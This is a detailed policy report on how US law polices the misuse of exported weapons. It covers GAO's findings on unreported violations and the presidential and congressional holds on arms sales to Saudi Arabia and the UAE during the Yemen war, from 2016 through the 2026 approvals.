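Under the U.S. Code, a violation can be substantial because of the quantities involved or because of "the gravity of the consequences regardless of the quantities involved". A single missile could be enough if it reached an enemy's engineers. Congress set no numerical threshold, and State Department officials told GAO that the decision was subjective. They might consider harm to the United States, the safeguarding of technology, the buyer's earlier violations and the effect on foreign relations. But they had no consistent records of earlier violations, and the effect on foreign relations is a poor measure of how serious a breach was and could easily lead officials to excuse an important ally.

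The words "may have occurred" mean that Congress should hear about a serious suspicion before anyone has proved it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (2012) explains that the President's report need not reach any conclusion. State Department officials told GAO, however, that they typically considered reporting only after they had confirmed a violation. That practice is hard to reconcile with the law, and under it an unfinished investigation produces no report.

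GAO reads the law as requiring a report to Congress on an unauthorised transfer only after the transfer is confirmed. The text is arguably stricter, because the duty begins when the President "receives any information" that a buyer has made such a transfer. Both readings cover transfers of any size, so officials had to tell Congress if they concluded that the UAE had given even one armoured vehicle from a government sale to a Yemeni militia without consent.

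The duty to report is narrower for weapons bought from companies. In comments printed in GAO's *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994), the State Department said it had to report unlawful transfers of these weapons only above $14 million for significant military equipment and $50 million for defence articles generally. A buyer that relies heavily on commercial sales, as the UAE does, could therefore pass on a fairly large consignment without the department having to report it.

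### How a buyer loses and regains eligibility

A buyer becomes ineligible if the President determines that it committed a substantial violation and reports this to Congress in writing. The Secretary of State can also make that determination under authority delegated by the President. Congress can make it by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

The penalty depends on which promise the buyer broke. A substantial breach of any of the three promises ends American credit and loan guarantees, but only a breach of the promise about purpose also ends cash sales and deliveries of weapons already ordered. GAO's summary of the law omits this difference, which matters greatly in the Gulf because Saudi Arabia and the UAE pay cash. On a plain reading of section 3, either government could give hundreds of missiles to a militia without triggering a ban on its next purchase, though the President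 could still stop the sale. A parallel rule in the Foreign Assistance Act ends military aid, which neither country relies on.

So the only breach that would trigger a ban on cash sales is misuse, which Golden Sentry is not designed to detect.

Sales can continue even after a formal finding of misuse. The President can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that ending them would have a "significant adverse impact on United States security", unless Congress has passed its own resolution against the buyer. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020), a separate exception lets the President make government sales worth up to $750 million a year regardless of the Arms Export Control Act, after determining that the sale is vital to national security.

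A buyer regains eligibility once the President determines that the violation has stopped and the buyer gives satisfactory assurances that it will not happen again. The law sets no minimum period of ineligibility and does not require the buyer to recover the weapons or punish anyone.

Presidents can suspend deliveries or revoke export licences without deciding whether the buyer broke its promises, and they can lift a suspension whenever they like. This is easier than making a formal finding of misuse, which would force them either to cut off a cash buyer or to explain to Congress in writing why they had not. That is probably the main reason formal findings are so rare.

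### The 158 incidents in DSCA's record

GAO's 2025 audit examined how officials had handled suspected violations since January 2019. Its data cover government-to-government transfers worldwide, and GAO does not name the countries behind the incidents. Some cases resemble the allegations about Yemen, but readers cannot tell from the public audit how many incidents involved Saudi Arabia or the UAE, or how officials handled those incidents.

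This is what DSCA's record contained in February 2025:

| | Some information on status or findings | No such information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 62 | 43 | 105 |
| Open | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| **Total** | **82** | **76** | **158** |

Of the 105 closed cases, 62 had some information, but 30 of those had no clear finding, such as whether the buyer had committed a violation. The other 32, about 30 percent of all closed cases, had clear findings, some of which may have cleared the buyer. The State Department had also confirmed two violations without entering its findings, so the record slightly understates what the department knew. Of the 53 open cases, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier.

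A case could be closed without being investigated. In April 2022, officials learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. DSCA's record contained the missile's serial number and showed that the case closed in 2024, but the State Department official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another case concerned a February 2020 allegation that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. It was still open five years later, and the official responsible did not remember it.

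Missing findings also affect the people who monitor the weapons. Officials in one local office had heard nothing about the results of investigations in their country, so they assumed the State Department had found no violations. If the department had confirmed one, the office would not have known to take extra precautions, and embassy staff would not have known to mention it when they assessed the buyer for another sale.

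GAO also looked closely at 12 incidents, each involving a different buyer. It picked them to show a variety of problems and outcomes, so the results do not represent all 158. The State Department could document its findings or actions in only two of the 12. While the incidents were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the 12 buyers.

That is an average of $3.8 billion per buyer, though one or two large customers could account for most of it. The total does not prove that the approvals were wrong, since some of the incidents may have been minor, and failing to fit a lock is a weak reason to refuse a buyer a radar. But officials should at least know what happened before they sell the buyer the same kind of weapon again. In one case outside this total, officials suspected that a buyer had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023. The investigation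 was still unfinished 15 months later, when the US government was considering providing that buyer with more weapons of a similar kind.

### Three violations reported to Congress

Between January 2019 and February 2025, the State Department told Congress about three violations, and it judged none of them substantial. It briefed Congress informally about a buyer that had not properly secured American equipment. It also sent written reports on two incidents in one country, where a hostile non-state group was operating US-supplied vehicles. The department took 30 weeks to reach its decision on the second incident and report it, although the law requires such reports "immediately".

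Many of the more than 150 other incidents were probably too minor to report, and GAO distinguishes between a missing lock and a transfer of weapons to an unauthorised unit. The department therefore did not necessarily break the law by not reporting these incidents, but it could not show that it had considered whether to report them. Officials could not confirm that they had told Congress about five apparently unauthorised transfers in DSCA's record, which section 3(e) would cover regardless of size. They kept no official files, so they searched old emails to answer GAO's questions.

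The department acted on some violations. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. This penalty works only against countries that receive American aid.

In the case of the fighter jets at unapproved bases, the department sent the buyer a letter. GAO does not name the country, but the case closely matches a dispute with Pakistan. *US rebuked Pak for F-16 misuse* (Jha, 2019) relayed a media report that Under Secretary Andrea Thompson had written to the head of Pakistan's air force that August. According to the Indian military writer Singh (2019), Thompson objected that Pakistan had moved F-16s and AMRAAM missiles to bases outside the terms of the sale. Thompson accepted Pakistan's explanation that it had done so for national defence, a permitted purpose, but still called the moves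 inconsistent with the Letter of Offer and Acceptance.

Thompson also complained that Pakistan had not let American officials assess security at the bases for four years, according to The Quint's *We Don't Comment on Bilateral Agreements* (2019). The State Department declined to discuss the letter publicly. If this is the case GAO describes, the public learned the buyer's name only through a leak.

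### Six recommendations

GAO made six recommendations to the State Department in September 2025:

- tell DSCA and embassies which incidents to report, and how quickly;
- set required steps and deadlines for investigations;
- assign responsibility for investigations in the department's manual;
- record the status and findings of each investigation;
- share those findings with DSCA and the local offices;
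- write a procedure for deciding whether to tell Congress, and document each decision.

The department agreed with all six recommendations. In late April 2026, GAO still listed every one as open and had not confirmed any action. Seven months is not long to develop a new investigation procedure, but naming the responsible office in a manual should take less time. Officials had already told GAO that other duties had delayed the investigation-tracking system they were developing in response to a 2022 recommendation. The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress* (2025) notes that GAO cannot force the department to act. Any pressure would therefore have to come from Congress.

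### Israel, Turkey and the word "may"

The Congressional Research Service found in 2012 that, since the major revision of arms export law in 1976, neither a President nor Congress had formally determined that any country had committed a substantial violation. Presidents had instead told Congress that a country "may" have done so, and sometimes suspended deliveries while they reviewed the matter.

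Israel was the most frequent subject of these reports. On 7 June 1981 it used American aircraft to bomb a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Secretary of State Alexander Haig reported a possible violation to Congress three days later, and President Reagan suspended the delivery of four F-16 fighters. He later extended the suspension to another ten F-16s and two F-15s, but lifted it on 17 August, after about ten weeks, and Israel received all the aircraft.

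During Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, American officials asked whether it had used US-supplied cluster bombs against civilian targets. The Reagan administration told Congress that July that Israel may have violated its agreement with the United States, and four days later it banned new exports of cluster bombs to Israel. Israel could still buy other weapons. The ban lasted until November 1988, although the administration never formally found a violation.

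Presidents have also used their discretion in the buyer's favour. When Israel bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunisia in 1985, the Reagan administration called the raid understandable as self-defence and found no violation. Because Congress left "self-defence" undefined, a President who wants to protect a sale can usually interpret the term broadly enough to do so.

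Congress imposed the broadest penalty through ordinary legislation rather than a finding under section 3. After Turkey used American equipment in Cyprus in 1974, Congress and President Ford disagreed about whether Turkey had committed a substantial violation, and Congress passed an embargo on sales, aid and deliveries. Ford delayed the embargo with temporary waivers until it took full effect in February 1975. Congress partly lifted it that October, and President Carter ended it in 1978.

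### Has any Gulf state become ineligible?

The United States has almost certainly not barred a Gulf state from buying American weapons because of a violation since 1976. The Congressional Research Service's finding rules out any such decision between 1976 and March 2012. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have kept buying American weapons since then, and the State Department considered none of the three violations it reported from 2019 to early 2025 substantial.

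Saudi Arabia came closest to testing the law in 1986, when it sent American bombs to Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War. The Saudi government told the State Department that 300 bombs, each weighing 2,000 pounds, had been "inadvertently mixed in" with a shipment of weapons from other countries. The department reported the transfer to Congress under section 3, describing it as a small quantity of unsophisticated weapons, although the bombs weighed 300 tons in total. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait, Saudis Supplied Iraq With U.S. Arms*, which drew on GAO's classified report, the notice did not mention bombs. An intelligence report put the number at 1,500, plus an unknown quantity of smaller bombs.

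After Saudi Arabia sent American bombs to Iraq without the required approval, the Reagan administration made no effort to get them back. In 1991, after the Gulf War, Saudi Arabia passed American equipment to Syria and Bangladesh, again without approval. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Saudis Gave Military Gear to 3 Countries* (1992) reported that the Saudis had called all three transfers inadvertent and promised not to repeat them. Congress learned of the Iraq transfer six months after the shipment, and of the other two only in March 1992. Later that year, President George H. W. Bush announced plans to sell Saudi Arabia more F-15s.

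The response may also have been mild because the White House had quietly approved the transfers, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from classified documents and interviews. The State Department denied giving the required approval, and GAO's investigators found no evidence of authorisation, though they had not focused on the role of American officials. If the newspaper was right, the failure was mainly in Washington, where officials bypassed the consent procedure and gave Congress a misleading account.

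Kuwait faced a similar allegation in 1984, over TOW missiles sent to Iraq. The State Department protested to the Kuwaiti government but later told GAO that it had not found the allegation credible.

In July 1990 a congressman's office heard that the UAE had passed 4,000 American mortar fuses to Iraq. GAO asked the US embassy to inspect the fuses in February 1991, during the Gulf War, but the embassy provided only a fax in which the UAE said it had received them for its own use. In May GAO asked to visit the warehouse, and the embassy refused to arrange it, citing political sensitivities. Embassy staff finally checked in July 1992, with the UAE's full cooperation, and accounted for every fuse. The UAE had not sent them to Iraq, and an earlier inspection could have established this.

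## Presidential holds and suspensions

Since 2016, presidents have withheld weapons and other military support from the Saudi-led coalition several times without finding that Saudi Arabia or the UAE had broken its end-use terms. A president can limit such a hold to a single type of weapon and can lift it without showing that the buyer has changed anything.

### Where a president can stop a sale

The President has the most freedom at the start of a sale, when the State Department can leave a request unanswered. It does not have to announce a refusal, so the public often learns of such a hold from leaks. The President does not have to make a sale that Congress fails to block, so even after notifying Congress, the Pentagon can withhold the Letter of Offer and Acceptance, and the State Department can withhold the licence for a commercial sale.

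A hold becomes more expensive once the two governments have signed a sale agreement. The standard terms let the United States suspend a government sale before delivery but make it responsible for its suppliers' termination costs. A commercial sale is legally easier to stop because, under the Arms Export Control Act, the Secretary of State can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice whenever the Secretary considers it advisable.

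After delivery, the President can withhold only further supplies and services, such as spare parts, repairs, ammunition or fuel. This still gives the President considerable power over an air force that flies American jets, but no president publicly used it to ground Saudi jets during the Yemen war.

According to GAO's 2022 audit, the first Trump administration's 2018 policy forbade an arms transfer if the government had actual knowledge that the buyer would use the weapons for war crimes, such as deliberate attacks on civilians. Otherwise, officials weighed the risk of abuse as one factor among several. The prohibition was unlikely to stop a Gulf sale, because the State Department could not show that it had investigated any Saudi or Emirati strike as possible misuse.

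### Cluster munitions and guidance kits, 2016

In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after human rights groups reported that the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen had used them near civilians. These weapons open in the air and scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of the smaller bombs fail to explode and can kill people years later.

US law allowed export of the American type, the CBU-105, only if no more than 1 percent of the small bombs failed to explode and the buyer agreed to use it only against clearly defined military targets and never where civilians were known to be present. These conditions were unusually specific, so officials could compare reports from Yemen with a clear standard, which section 4's list of permitted purposes does not provide, but they still chose a quiet suspension over a finding of violation.

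The United States continued to supply other weapons. The administration set no end date for the suspension, and in August 2016 the manufacturer, Textron, said it would stop making the CBU-105. In December Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop using a British-made cluster bomb. But the American suspension did little to stop the coalition from using cluster munitions it had bought elsewhere. Amnesty International reported that the coalition fired Brazilian-made cluster rockets into residential parts of the city of Saada in February 2017.

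The second hold followed the coalition's bombing of a funeral hall in Sana'a on 8 October 2016, which killed about 140 people. The White House ordered a review of its support for the coalition. In December officials disclosed that they had stopped a planned sale of about 16,000 bomb guidance kits, worth roughly $350 million, citing systemic problems in how the coalition chose its targets.

The United States kept refuelling coalition aircraft in flight and sharing intelligence on threats to the Saudi border. The State Department also approved a possible $3.5 billion sale of transport helicopters to Saudi Arabia that month.

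Supporters of the kits argued that a pilot without them would drop unguided bombs, which miss more often. Guidance can keep a bomb aimed at a missile launcher from hitting the house next door, but if commanders choose a funeral as the target, it makes the bomb more likely to hit the mourners. Officials had identified target selection as the problem, which the kits could do little to fix, and the bomb that hit the school bus in August 2018 was laser-guided.

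This hold lasted about five months. On 19 May 2017, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh, his administration notified Congress of about $510 million in guided munitions for Saudi Arabia, including the kits. Around the same time, Saudi Arabia promised tighter rules for its air strikes and sought American military training worth up to $750 million, some of it on avoiding civilian casualties. According to GAO, a Pentagon institute taught the law of armed conflict at the Saudi War College that May and again in each of the next three years.

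### Khashoggi's killing and the end of refuelling, 2018

After Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, the Trump administration punished individuals but did not restrict arms sales. The State Department moved to revoke the visas of 21 Saudis or bar them from getting new ones. In November the Treasury froze any American assets of 17 Saudis it linked to the killing, including a senior adviser to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, but it did not sanction the crown prince himself.

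Trump refused to cancel weapons contracts, arguing that Russia and China would take the business. He put Saudi Arabia's planned arms purchases at $110 billion. Saudi Arabia signed $44.6 billion in government sales over fiscal years 2015 to 2021, according to GAO, so Trump greatly overstated what a suspension would have cost. His argument about rivals was stronger, but only in the long run, because an air force built around American jets cannot switch quickly to Russian or Chinese ones. Germany, a much smaller supplier, did halt its arms exports to Saudi Arabia.

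In February 2021 President Biden published the intelligence agencies' conclusion that the Saudi crown prince had approved the operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. His administration put visa restrictions on 76 Saudis and sanctioned a former deputy intelligence chief and the unit whose members had taken part. Biden, like Trump, did not penalize the crown prince. Neither president announced a hold on weapons as a penalty for the murder, but the killing probably made later restrictions over Yemen easier to defend in Washington.

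The United States ended aerial refuelling of Saudi-led coalition aircraft in November 2018, five weeks after the killing of Jamal Khashoggi. Both governments presented this as a Saudi request. Saudi Arabia said the coalition could now refuel its own aircraft, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis supported the decision. Members of Congress had been pressing for an end to refuelling, so the request may have spared both governments an open dispute.

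Refuelling was the most direct American contribution to the bombing. It lets a jet stay in the air longer while the crew waits for a target, as in the "dynamic" strikes that a former State Department adviser blamed for most civilian casualties. Flight services, which include refuelling, made up 71 percent of the value of the logistical support the Pentagon authorised for the two countries from 2015 to 2021, according to GAO data. But by late 2018 American tankers were serving only about a fifth of the coalition aircraft that refuelled in the air, so the coalition could continue bombing without them. Weapons sales, training and some intelligence sharing continued.

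### Biden's limit on "offensive" support, 2021–2024

In January 2021, a week after Biden took office, the State Department paused its pending arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE to review them. On 4 February Biden announced that the United States would end its support for offensive operations in Yemen, including "relevant arms sales". He also promised to keep helping Saudi Arabia defend itself against missile and drone attacks.

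The State Department then paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia because of concerns about civilian harm, officials told GAO. Press reports identified the sales as 3,000 small guided bombs from Boeing, worth $290 million, and 7,500 guided bombs from Raytheon, worth $478 million. Congress had received notice of both in the last weeks of the Trump administration. The UAE's main pending package, which included F-35 fighters, cleared the review in April.

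US officials continued to approve support they considered defensive. In September 2021 the State Department approved up to $500 million in maintenance for Saudi military helicopters, including Apache attack helicopters. In November it approved air-to-air missiles. In August 2022 it approved about $3 billion in Patriot interceptors for Saudi Arabia and more than $2 billion in missile defence equipment for the UAE.

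State Department officials told GAO that they had no specific definitions of "offensive weapons" and "defensive weapons", but considered threats to Saudi Arabia's borders and infrastructure when deciding which was which. Officials at the US Military Training Mission in Riyadh said that the Arms Export Control Act required everything the United States sold to Saudi Arabia through government sales to be for defensive purposes, but they could not define defensive equipment either. Under that interpretation, a ban on offensive sales would not block any government sales.

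### An air-to-air missile and a guided bomb

The missiles approved in November 2021 were AMRAAMs. When senators tried to block the sale the next month, the White House said in a statement quoted by GAO that the missiles defended against cross-border air attacks and that Saudi Arabia did not use them against ground targets. This was a good argument because the Houthis were sending armed drones into Saudi Arabia.

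But even air-to-air missiles have offensive uses. In July 2026 the Houthis claimed that Saudi fighters had tried to prevent an Iranian airliner from landing in Sana'a, according to Axios' *Trump gave Saudi crown prince his backing for risky strikes on Houthis* (2026). A fighter can intimidate an airliner because it could shoot it down, and air-to-air missiles are part of that threat. Saudi Arabia feared that such flights would bring the Houthis weapons, so it could describe an interception as self-defence, while the Houthis would see it as part of a blockade.

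A guided bomb such as the JDAM-ER, which Saudi Arabia sought in 2026, is harder to classify. It is an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit and folding wings, and it can glide more than 70 km, according to Jennings in *US approves JDAM-ER munitions for Saudi Arabia*. A Saudi pilot could use it to destroy a launcher that was about to fire at a Saudi city, without leaving Saudi airspace if the launcher was close to the border. The same pilot could fly further south and use an identical bomb on a bridge or power station in Sana'a. The extra range makes the flight safer for the crew in both cases, so it does not indicate the purpose of the strike.

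The difference between offensive and defensive use lies mostly in the target and the reason for attacking it, which American officials rarely learn. In practice, Biden's policy worked as a ban on new sales of munitions for hitting targets on the ground. The ban was cruder than the President's wording, but it was easier to apply than the end-use terms because officials could do so at the point of sale, without investigating anything in Yemen. It did not affect the bombs Saudi Arabia already had, and Americans could keep maintaining aircraft that carried them.

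### How the limit ended

In August 2024, after three and a half years, the State Department lifted its suspension of air-to-ground munitions sales to Saudi Arabia and returned to judging them case by case. Officials said Saudi Arabia had met its commitments. They said that since the April 2022 truce it had carried out no air strikes in Yemen, and attacks from Yemen into Saudi Arabia had largely stopped.

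That was a reasonable ground for lifting the limit, but the administration had never published its conditions for doing so. Biden had not said in 2021 how many months without strikes would be enough, or whether Saudi Arabia also had to compensate victims or change how it chose targets. The administration had other reasons to please Saudi Arabia in 2024. It was negotiating a defence pact with the kingdom and hoped the Saudis would establish relations with Israel.

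The table compares the main episodes.

| Episode | What the US held back | Stated reason | What kept flowing | How long, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions, May 2016 | Transfers to Saudi Arabia | Use near civilians | Other bombs, refuelling | No announced end; Textron decided in August 2016 to stop production |
| Guidance kits, December 2016 | About 16,000 kits for Saudi Arabia | Poor choice of targets | Refuelling, helicopters, border intelligence | Five months; Trump reversed it |
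| Khashoggi's killing, October 2018 | No weapons; visas and assets of individuals | Murder of a journalist | All arms sales | No arms hold to lift |
| Refuelling, November 2018 | Aerial refuelling of coalition aircraft | Coalition said it could refuel its own | Weapons, training, some intelligence | GAO still described it as terminated in 2022 |
| "Offensive" support, February 2021 | Two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia, then new air-to-ground munitions | Civilian harm and ending the war | Air defence, air-to-air missiles, maintenance | Three and a half years; Biden lifted it, citing the truce |

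### The approvals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began by approving a fairly modest quantity of guided rockets for Saudi Arabia. DSCA's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2025) announced the sale of 2,000 in March 2025, for an estimated $100 million. Six weeks later, the State Department approved $3.5 billion of AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, according to DSCA's *Major Arms Sales*.

In May 2026 the Pentagon published a notice upgrading an earlier Saudi purchase of small guided bombs. The Department of Defense's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) identifies the original sale as the 3,000 bombs of December 2020, which press reports had listed as one of two sales paused in 2021. PolicyRisk's *US Boosts Saudi Arms Deal to $2.8B with 10,000 Smart Bombs* (2026), a summary of the notice, reports that the change added 10,000 bombs and raised the value from $290 million to nearly $2.8 billion.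 If those figures are right, the sale that a president had stopped over civilian harm now includes more than four times as many bombs.

The next approval followed a Saudi attack on Sana'a airport on 13 July 2026. According to Axios, the bombing came as an Iranian airliner was bringing back a Houthi delegation. An American official claimed the aircraft also carried weapons, missile parts and military experts. Yemen's recognised government said its own forces had struck the airport (Al-Monitor, *Yemen’s Houthis accuse Saudi Arabia of striking Sanaa airport*, 2026), but the American officials who spoke to Axios attributed the strike to Saudi Arabia.

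Those officials also described how Saudi Arabia had sought support in Washington before the strike. Its ambassador met Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the Thursday before it. On Friday Rubio spoke to the Saudi foreign minister, shortly before the call in which Trump gave the crown prince his backing. Two days after the strike, the State Department announced the $1.96 billion sale of up to 20,000 guided rocket kits. The kits were probably not a reward for the attack, since a sale of this size takes much longer than a weekend to prepare, but the administration did not delay the announcement because of the attack.

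According to Breaking Defense's *US clears nearly $2 billion in precision weapons for Saudi Arabia* (2026), the State Department said the kits, half of them for ground targets, would improve Saudi Arabia's "air-to-air, and air-to-ground self-defense capability". The defensive case for the air-to-air kits is strong. Zafer Al Ajami, a retired Kuwaiti air force colonel, told the outlet that the kits turn cheap rockets into interceptors, so expensive Patriot missiles are not used up on drones. That argument does not apply to the 10,000 kits for ground targets, although Saudi Arabia could use some of them against launch sites.

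The administration had approved a narrower version for the UAE weeks earlier. A Federal Register (2026) notice dated 1 May covers 1,500 guidance sections, all in the air-to-air variant, priced at $147.6 million according to Breaking Defense (2026). The UAE had asked for that variant, so this was not necessarily an American restriction. But it shows that Washington could have limited the Saudi sale to interceptors by approving only that variant, without having to monitor how pilots used them.

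On 25 July the Houthis said they had fired missiles and drones at Saudi oil facilities in response to Saudi air strikes on the port city of Hodeida (Fortune, 2026). On 4 September the State Department approved the JDAM-ERs for an estimated $5 billion. It approved $750 million of AGT-1500 engines for Saudi Arabia on the same day (Shakil and Martinez, 2026).

The bomb sale covers 5,004 bombs of 500 pounds and 5,000 of 2,000 pounds, with a guidance kit for each, according to UK Defence Journal. The State Department justified it as strengthening "homeland defense". A 2,000-pound bomb can help defend a country by destroying a buried missile store, but in a town it can kill people well beyond its target. Officials would have held this kind of sale under Biden's limit.

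Together, the May, July and September notices would allow Saudi Arabia to buy about 30,000 new guided weapons for ground targets. The UN estimates that the coalition carried out 23,000 air strikes from 2015 to 2021. A strike can use several weapons, and Saudi Arabia may buy fewer than the notices allow, but it could fight another long air war with a stockpile of this size.

The UAE also received approvals for ground-attack weapons. In March the administration approved a $1.864 billion emergency package of air-launched weapons, according to Jennings's *US approves emergency F-16 weapons for UAE*. The official notice, published on govinfo (2026), lists 1,500 small guided bombs and 1,200 guidance kits for larger bombs. In early October the State Department approved a $1 billion sale of precision rocket guidance to the UAE, according to CNA's *US approves $1 billion arms sale to UAE* (2026).

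### Special conditions on the 2026 sales

The public descriptions of the Saudi sales contain no special limit on use in Yemen. DeCamp's *US Approves Nearly $2 Billion Arms Sale for Saudi Arabia* reports that the July sale would bring 15 American officials and 15 contractors to the kingdom for an extended period. Their stated tasks are programme and technical reviews, training and maintenance. They might hear how Saudi crews use the rockets, but their stated tasks do not include checking this. The September bomb sale would not require any additional Americans to be stationed in the kingdom, according to UK Defence Journal.

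There may be private conditions, because these announcements normally leave out most contract terms. A general Pentagon policy may also apply. According to GAO, the Pentagon has required certain munitions sales since November 2019 to include an American system for planning strikes, unless the buyer already has an adequate one. The system includes software and training for calculating a target's exact position, choosing a suitable weapon and estimating the harm to nearby civilians and buildings.

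Software and training for estimating civilian harm are a more useful safeguard than another written promise, because they give Saudi officers the means to foresee that harm. Pentagon staff can also confirm that the software arrived and that the officers attended the courses, but those checks don't show whether a commander ran the estimate before a strike or ignored the result.

### Did the holds change conduct?

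The best evidence that holds and suspensions changed the coalition's conduct comes from late 2018. In December, a month after American refuelling ended, the warring parties agreed in Stockholm to a ceasefire around Hodeida, and the coalition gave up its offensive to capture the city. But it was also under other pressure. American officials had publicly called for a ceasefire, the Senate was moving against American involvement in the war, and aid agencies were warning that a battle for the port could cause famine. The coalition may well have stopped because it feared losing more American support, though losing the tankers alone would hardly have forced it to.

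The hold on guidance kits probably helped bring about the Saudi training purchase and the promise of tighter rules. It is much less clear whether those saved lives. US Air Force officers assessed Saudi progress in reducing civilian harm between October 2017 and February 2019, a period that included the school bus strike. But GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not fully measured what its training and advice had achieved. By September 2021, with Biden's limit in force, two of the three American advisers Saudi Arabia paid to work in its defence ministry had left. Nobody planned to replace them, because the two governments had amended the contract to reduce the number of advisers.

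The evidence of a change in Saudi behaviour is weakest for Biden's limit, even though it lasted three and a half years. The Houthis' advance on the city of Marib intensified in the month of Biden's speech, and GAO describes air strikes on Sana'a in response. In January 2022 the coalition bombed a detention centre in Saada, killing about 90 people, and Amnesty International identified the weapon as an American laser-guided bomb. The strikes stopped with the truce that April, 14 months after the limit began. They did not resume when Biden lifted the limit, which suggests the truce mattered more than the limit did.

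Saudi restraint may also have been a response to Houthi missiles and drones. After an attack on Saudi oil installations in September 2019, which the Houthis claimed and Washington blamed on Iran, Saudi Arabia opened talks with the Houthis. The UN envoy reported in November that coalition air strikes had fallen by almost 80 percent in two weeks. The United States had not imposed a new hold before that drop.

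The claim that holds only delay purchases fits the guided weapons well. Trump released the kits within months, and the small guided bombs paused in 2021 returned in a much larger order. Total sales are less reliable evidence. Agreements with the two countries fell from $14.7 billion in fiscal year 2018 to $1.5 billion in 2021, but GAO also found declines in 2016, 2017 and 2020. A few very large contracts can change a year's total, so the fall does not show that Biden's limit reduced demand.

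A delay can still matter in a war if it keeps weapons from arriving before the fighting ends. The 10,500 bombs that Biden reportedly paused might have reached Saudi Arabia before the truce if manufacturers had delivered them unusually fast. Most would probably have arrived later, in which case the pause kept few bombs out of the fighting. To reduce the bombing in 2021, Biden would have had to withhold things the Saudi air force needed that year, such as spare parts and maintenance for its jets. That would also have weakened Saudi defences against Houthi drones, since the same jets shot them down.

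## How Congress has tried to block or condition sales

A president can lift a hold at any time, but a restriction in law normally lasts until it expires or Congress changes it. Such a law is very hard to pass over a president's objection, however. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), although lawmakers have delayed some sales and changed the contents of others.

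### Informal review and holds

Congress usually hears about a large sale before the formal notice. The Pentagon promised this early warning in a letter of February 1976. Since 2012 the State Department has followed a procedure called tiered review, in which it tells the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before it sends the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Members can then ask questions and request changes in private, without exposing the buyer to a public dispute.

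If the chair or senior minority member of either committee objects to a sale, the State Department has traditionally waited. This objection, called a congressional hold, lets any of four people delay a sale, including two from the minority party in their chamber. A hold has no time limit, but it also has no legal force, and the State Department's inspector general noted in 2020 that the department could go ahead despite one. The Stimson Center still counts holds among the few practical tools Congress has, because the formal procedure is much harder to use.

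### The formal notice and the veto

The formal notice starts a 30-day review period, which keeps running while Congress is in recess. Any senator can introduce a resolution of disapproval. If the committee has not reported on it within ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to remove it from the committee through a motion to discharge. The motion gets at most an hour of debate and needs only a simple majority. The arms sales law provides no equivalent procedure in the House, so the House Foreign Affairs Committee can stop a resolution by not acting on it.

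A resolution that passes both chambers goes to the President, whose administration proposed the sale and who will almost certainly veto it. Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can save the sale by voting against the override.

Until 1983, the two chambers of Congress could block a sale without the President's signature. That year the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that this kind of congressional veto was unconstitutional, and Congress later rewrote the arms sales law to require a joint resolution.

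Lawmakers can win conditions on an arms sale even when they fail to block it. In 1981 President Reagan wanted to sell Saudi Arabia airborne radar planes known as AWACS. The House objected, and Reagan made written commitments about the sale before the Senate narrowly let it proceed. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring him to certify, before delivery, that those commitments had been met.

In 1986 Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia a package of missiles that included Stingers, which a soldier can fire at aircraft from the shoulder. The Senate voted 73–22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356–62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, but the same day he responded to opponents by dropping the Stingers, the weapon that worried them most. Sixty-six senators then voted to override the veto, one short of the number needed, and Saudi Arabia got the other missiles.

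Congress can also stop a sale through ordinary legislation at any point before delivery. This too needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority, but members can attach the restriction to a budget or defence bill that the President does not want to veto. As with a presidential hold, stopping a sale after the buyer has signed costs more and does more damage to relations with the buyer.

### The emergency waiver

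The President can skip the 30-day review by stating in the formal notice that an emergency requires an immediate sale "in the national security interests of the United States". The notice must describe the emergency and justify the claim in detail. The law does not define an emergency, limit the value of the sales, or require anyone outside the executive branch to agree that an emergency exists.

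Before 2019, presidents had used the waiver for Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Since then, presidents of both parties have used it. The Biden administration used it for ammunition and other equipment for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024, and twice for Israel in December 2023.

### The dispute over guided munitions, 2018–2019

In June 2018 Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, placed a hold on a planned sale of about $2 billion in guided munitions to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. He said the administration had not answered his concerns about civilian deaths in Yemen. The State Department respected the hold for almost 11 months, during which the coalition bombed the school bus and Saudi agents killed Khashoggi.

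On 24 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency because of threats from Iran and ordered the State Department to immediately complete the notices for 22 pending transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. *U.S. Arms Sales to the Middle East* (Sharp, Blanchard and Thomas, 2019) reported a week later that the transfers were worth about $8.1 billion and included guided munitions for both Gulf states. Pompeo said he intended the declaration to be a one-time event.

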